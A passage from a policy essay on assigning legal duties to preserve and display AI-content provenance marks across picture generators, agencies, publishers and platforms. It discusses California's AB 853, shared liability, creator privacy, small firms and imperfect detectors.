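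A literal ban on breaking a manifest would also outlaw every small copy on the web, because resizing a picture, such as the one of the flooded street, changes its hash and so breaks the manifest. A workable rule would let a business replace the mark with an accurate new one, and would have to specify whether careless removal is a violation. Requiring intent to deceive would let the newspaper's publishing system go on deleting every mark, while counting any loss would make the newspaper liable for a fault in software it rents.

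The company that can preserve marks most cheaply may therefore be outside the chain. As with shop software, one update by the maker of a publishing system can preserve marks on thousands of websites. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025) applies similar reasoning to cameras, noting that the limited number of manufacturers makes enforcement more feasible. A law could require such software to preserve marks by default and punish only businesses that switch the setting off.

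No rule against removal can help with a picture that never had a mark.

### The last business before the viewer

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which sponsored AB 853, wanted large platforms to show where content came from. It described the label as a factual tool that lets people decide for themselves what to trust. Consumer Reports also supported the bill and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)*, argued that marks become more useful if platforms must display their contents.

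The Assembly committee also argues that the earlier law left the work of checking to viewers, who had to find a detection tool and use it themselves. If a deepfake had 160,000 viewers, about the median in the August 2026 sample of ordinary feeds, and each spent 30 seconds checking it, together they would spend more than 1,300 hours, while the platform can read the file's metadata once, in a fraction of a second.

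Platforms are also the hardest link for deceivers to avoid. They handle both pictures that were sold and reposts by individuals, and they can compare an unmarked upload with earlier copies. But they don't know first-hand how a picture was made, and they have little reason to check carefully if labels make posts less popular.

TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that a rule for large platforms misses fringe services, which are the least likely to follow voluntary standards. This is true, but a fake usually needs a large platform to reach a large audience. The associations also found it unclear whether a platform that shows a preview of the newspaper's article would be responsible for the picture's marks, since the picture may still be on the newspaper's server. It would help to separate the duties, so that whoever stores the picture has to preserve the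 mark and whoever shows it to the viewer has to display a label.

Two American court cases from the 1990s show how a badly written duty can discourage checking. Zittrain recounts that a court treated the online service CompuServe as a mere distributor of an allegedly libelous newsletter because it believed the service couldn't screen uploads. Another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because it did screen its message boards. Until Congress changed the law in 1996, Prodigy could have lowered its risk by screening less. A platform that is liable only for AI marks it has read has the same reason not to check, so a duty to look for marks has to apply whether or not the platform already does so.

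### Liability shared along the chain

Paul Melcher and the German picture agencies' association both favour shared responsibility. One argument for it is that it gives every business a reason to check. Melcher also argues in Kaptur that a network of agencies can correct mistakes after publication, which he thinks may be the most realistic guarantee available. The network that spread SalamPix's fakes, for example, also exposed and withdrew them.

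The argument about correction is stronger than it first appears, because a business that bears all of the cost has a reason to investigate quietly, or not at all. Belga warned ANP, and ANP warned RTL Nieuws. If ANP alone had been liable for every SalamPix picture it had sold, it would have exposed itself to a lawsuit by warning RTL. Kraakman's 1998 survey describes the same problem inside companies, which may monitor too little if what they learn by monitoring can be used against them.

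Sharing liability can also weaken the incentive to check suppliers. Suppose a bad supplier causes an expected loss of €8,000 a year, split equally among four businesses, and a check that costs €3,000 would prevent it. A business that paid for the check alone would avoid only €2,000 of its own losses, so none would do it, although the four together would be €5,000 better off. A business that bore the whole loss would have reason to pay for the check.

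Joint liability is one way to fix this. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a *Virginia Law Review* article about the securities industry, compares several gatekeepers with people who have jointly caused an injury. It identifies gaps that arise when firms divide the checking between them, and suggests reforms to compel them to cooperate. In the picture trade, a simpler approach would be to give each business its own duty and make it pay for the harm caused by neglecting it. The second agency would pay if it deleted the library's AI flag, and the newspaper would pay if it left a picture online after a kill notice.

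California has already divided some of the work through a three-step plan to label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and show both labels online (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2713 (Wicks)*, 2026). The plan includes no task for libraries, agencies or newspapers.

The table compares the five positions on the tests that matter most.

| Who carries the duty | Knowledge of origin | Cost | Own incentive | Reach over liars and unmarked tools | Ease of enforcement |
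|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | First-hand | Very low per picture | Weak; some customers prefer no mark | None once someone takes a screenshot or uses an unmarked tool | Easy to test known tools, hard for open models |
| Seller, with marketplace checks | Usually first-hand for the seller, second-hand for the marketplace | Low to declare, high to check | Mixed; honesty can cost sales | Some, but only over pictures for sale | Accounts and contracts help; lies are hard to prove |
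| Everyone, by a rule against removal | Not needed | Low once software supports it | Weak, because the benefit goes to others | None if there was never a mark | Simple test, but very many businesses |
| Last publisher or platform | Only from marks, declarations or detection | Low to read marks, high to detect | Mixed; labels build trust but may cost views | Widest, with errors | Easy for a few large platforms, hard for small sites |
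| Everyone, by shared liability | Combined, if businesses pass it on | Can duplicate checks | Depends on each one's share | Wide, if someone has to detect | Hard unless each business has a defined job |

### Privacy of creators

Any duty to preserve marks could expose people who made the content, and the risk is greater for a photographer in Tehran than for a designer in Hamburg. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges in its study of possible harms that state actors might misuse the system and that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. Creators are supposed to choose whether to include personal details, but a camera or app might not give them that choice.

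The usual reply is to protect only the information that viewers need. California distinguishes *system provenance data*, such as the name of the AI tool, from personal data that someone could link to a user. The July 2025 version of AB 853 would have barred platforms from stripping the first kind or keeping the second. That division is sensible, but the bill didn't count information inside a digital signature as personal, even though a signature can identify the person who made it.

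Some creators also want their names to stay. The Assembly committee mentions photojournalists, who may need to prove that a picture is theirs. A rule could therefore make the AI entry compulsory and let creators decide whether to include their names. This would give SAG-AFTRA less than it wants, because an entry saying "made with AI" doesn't identify who made a fake, but a court could still order the AI company to search its records.

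### Small firms

A large platform can assign engineers to preserve marks, while a picture agency with three employees probably can't. California exempts platforms with two million monthly users or fewer, and the EU lowers the maximum fines for small businesses. Exempting companies by size is easy to understand, but an image can lose its mark at a small agency just as completely as at a large one.

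Varying the duty by agency size would be more precise. A rule could require small agencies to declare and preserve the AI records they receive, but not to run detectors or investigate suppliers abroad. Copying an AI flag into a delivery note takes seconds, and the Content Authenticity Initiative publishes free code for writing credentials. The cost to small agencies would then depend mostly on their software, which is another reason to put part of the duty on the software's makers.

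### Detectors that make mistakes

The technology can't yet support a strict duty to detect unmarked AI fakes. Slaughter and May explain that the EU's Code makes forensic detection optional because it isn't mature enough. A platform that had to pay for every fake it missed would have the same reason to flag too much as China's platforms do. Zittrain cites research predicting such excessive caution when online gatekeepers are liable regardless of fault.

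The law could instead specify the steps a platform must take. Huang gives the example of HSBC, which paid a fine of $85 million for inadequate monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing. The authorities did not have to prove that the bank had caused a particular crime. The law could similarly require a platform to read all standard marks, examine posts that spread quickly and answer complaints within a day. The platform would not be liable for a convincing fake that passed those checks.

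Whoever runs a detector could also respond to its result by asking for more evidence, such as the camera's original file, instead of applying a label. This works for a supplier who is under contract and reachable by email, but it works poorly for an anonymous account, whose post may reach most of its audience before anyone replies.

### Contracts that move the cost

No matter who has the legal duty, the stronger party may pass the cost to the weaker one. A magazine legally required to label AI pictures can demand that its agencies pay any fine, and the agencies can demand the same of photographers.

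Kraakman's survey suggests that if both businesses can pay for the harm and negotiate cheaply, which one the law first makes liable has little effect on how carefully they work, because they will adjust the price between them. Problems arise when the business that accepts the liability can't pay. Suppose a fake would cost €1 million and has a 1% chance of occurring each year, so the expected annual loss is €10,000. An agency that could pay at most €250,000 before going bankrupt expects to lose only €2,500. It won't buy a €4,000 check that would remove the risk, even though the check costs less than the €10,000 expected loss. A magazine that could pay the full €1 million would buy it.

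Lawmakers can limit such transfers without banning ordinary warranties. Calabresi and Melamed call a right *inalienable* if its holder may not sell it, and a law could treat certain duties the same way. The magazine could still ask the agency to guarantee that a photograph is genuine, and to refund the price if it isn't. But if the magazine's own website deleted the AI mark, the magazine would have to pay the fine itself, whatever the agency had signed.
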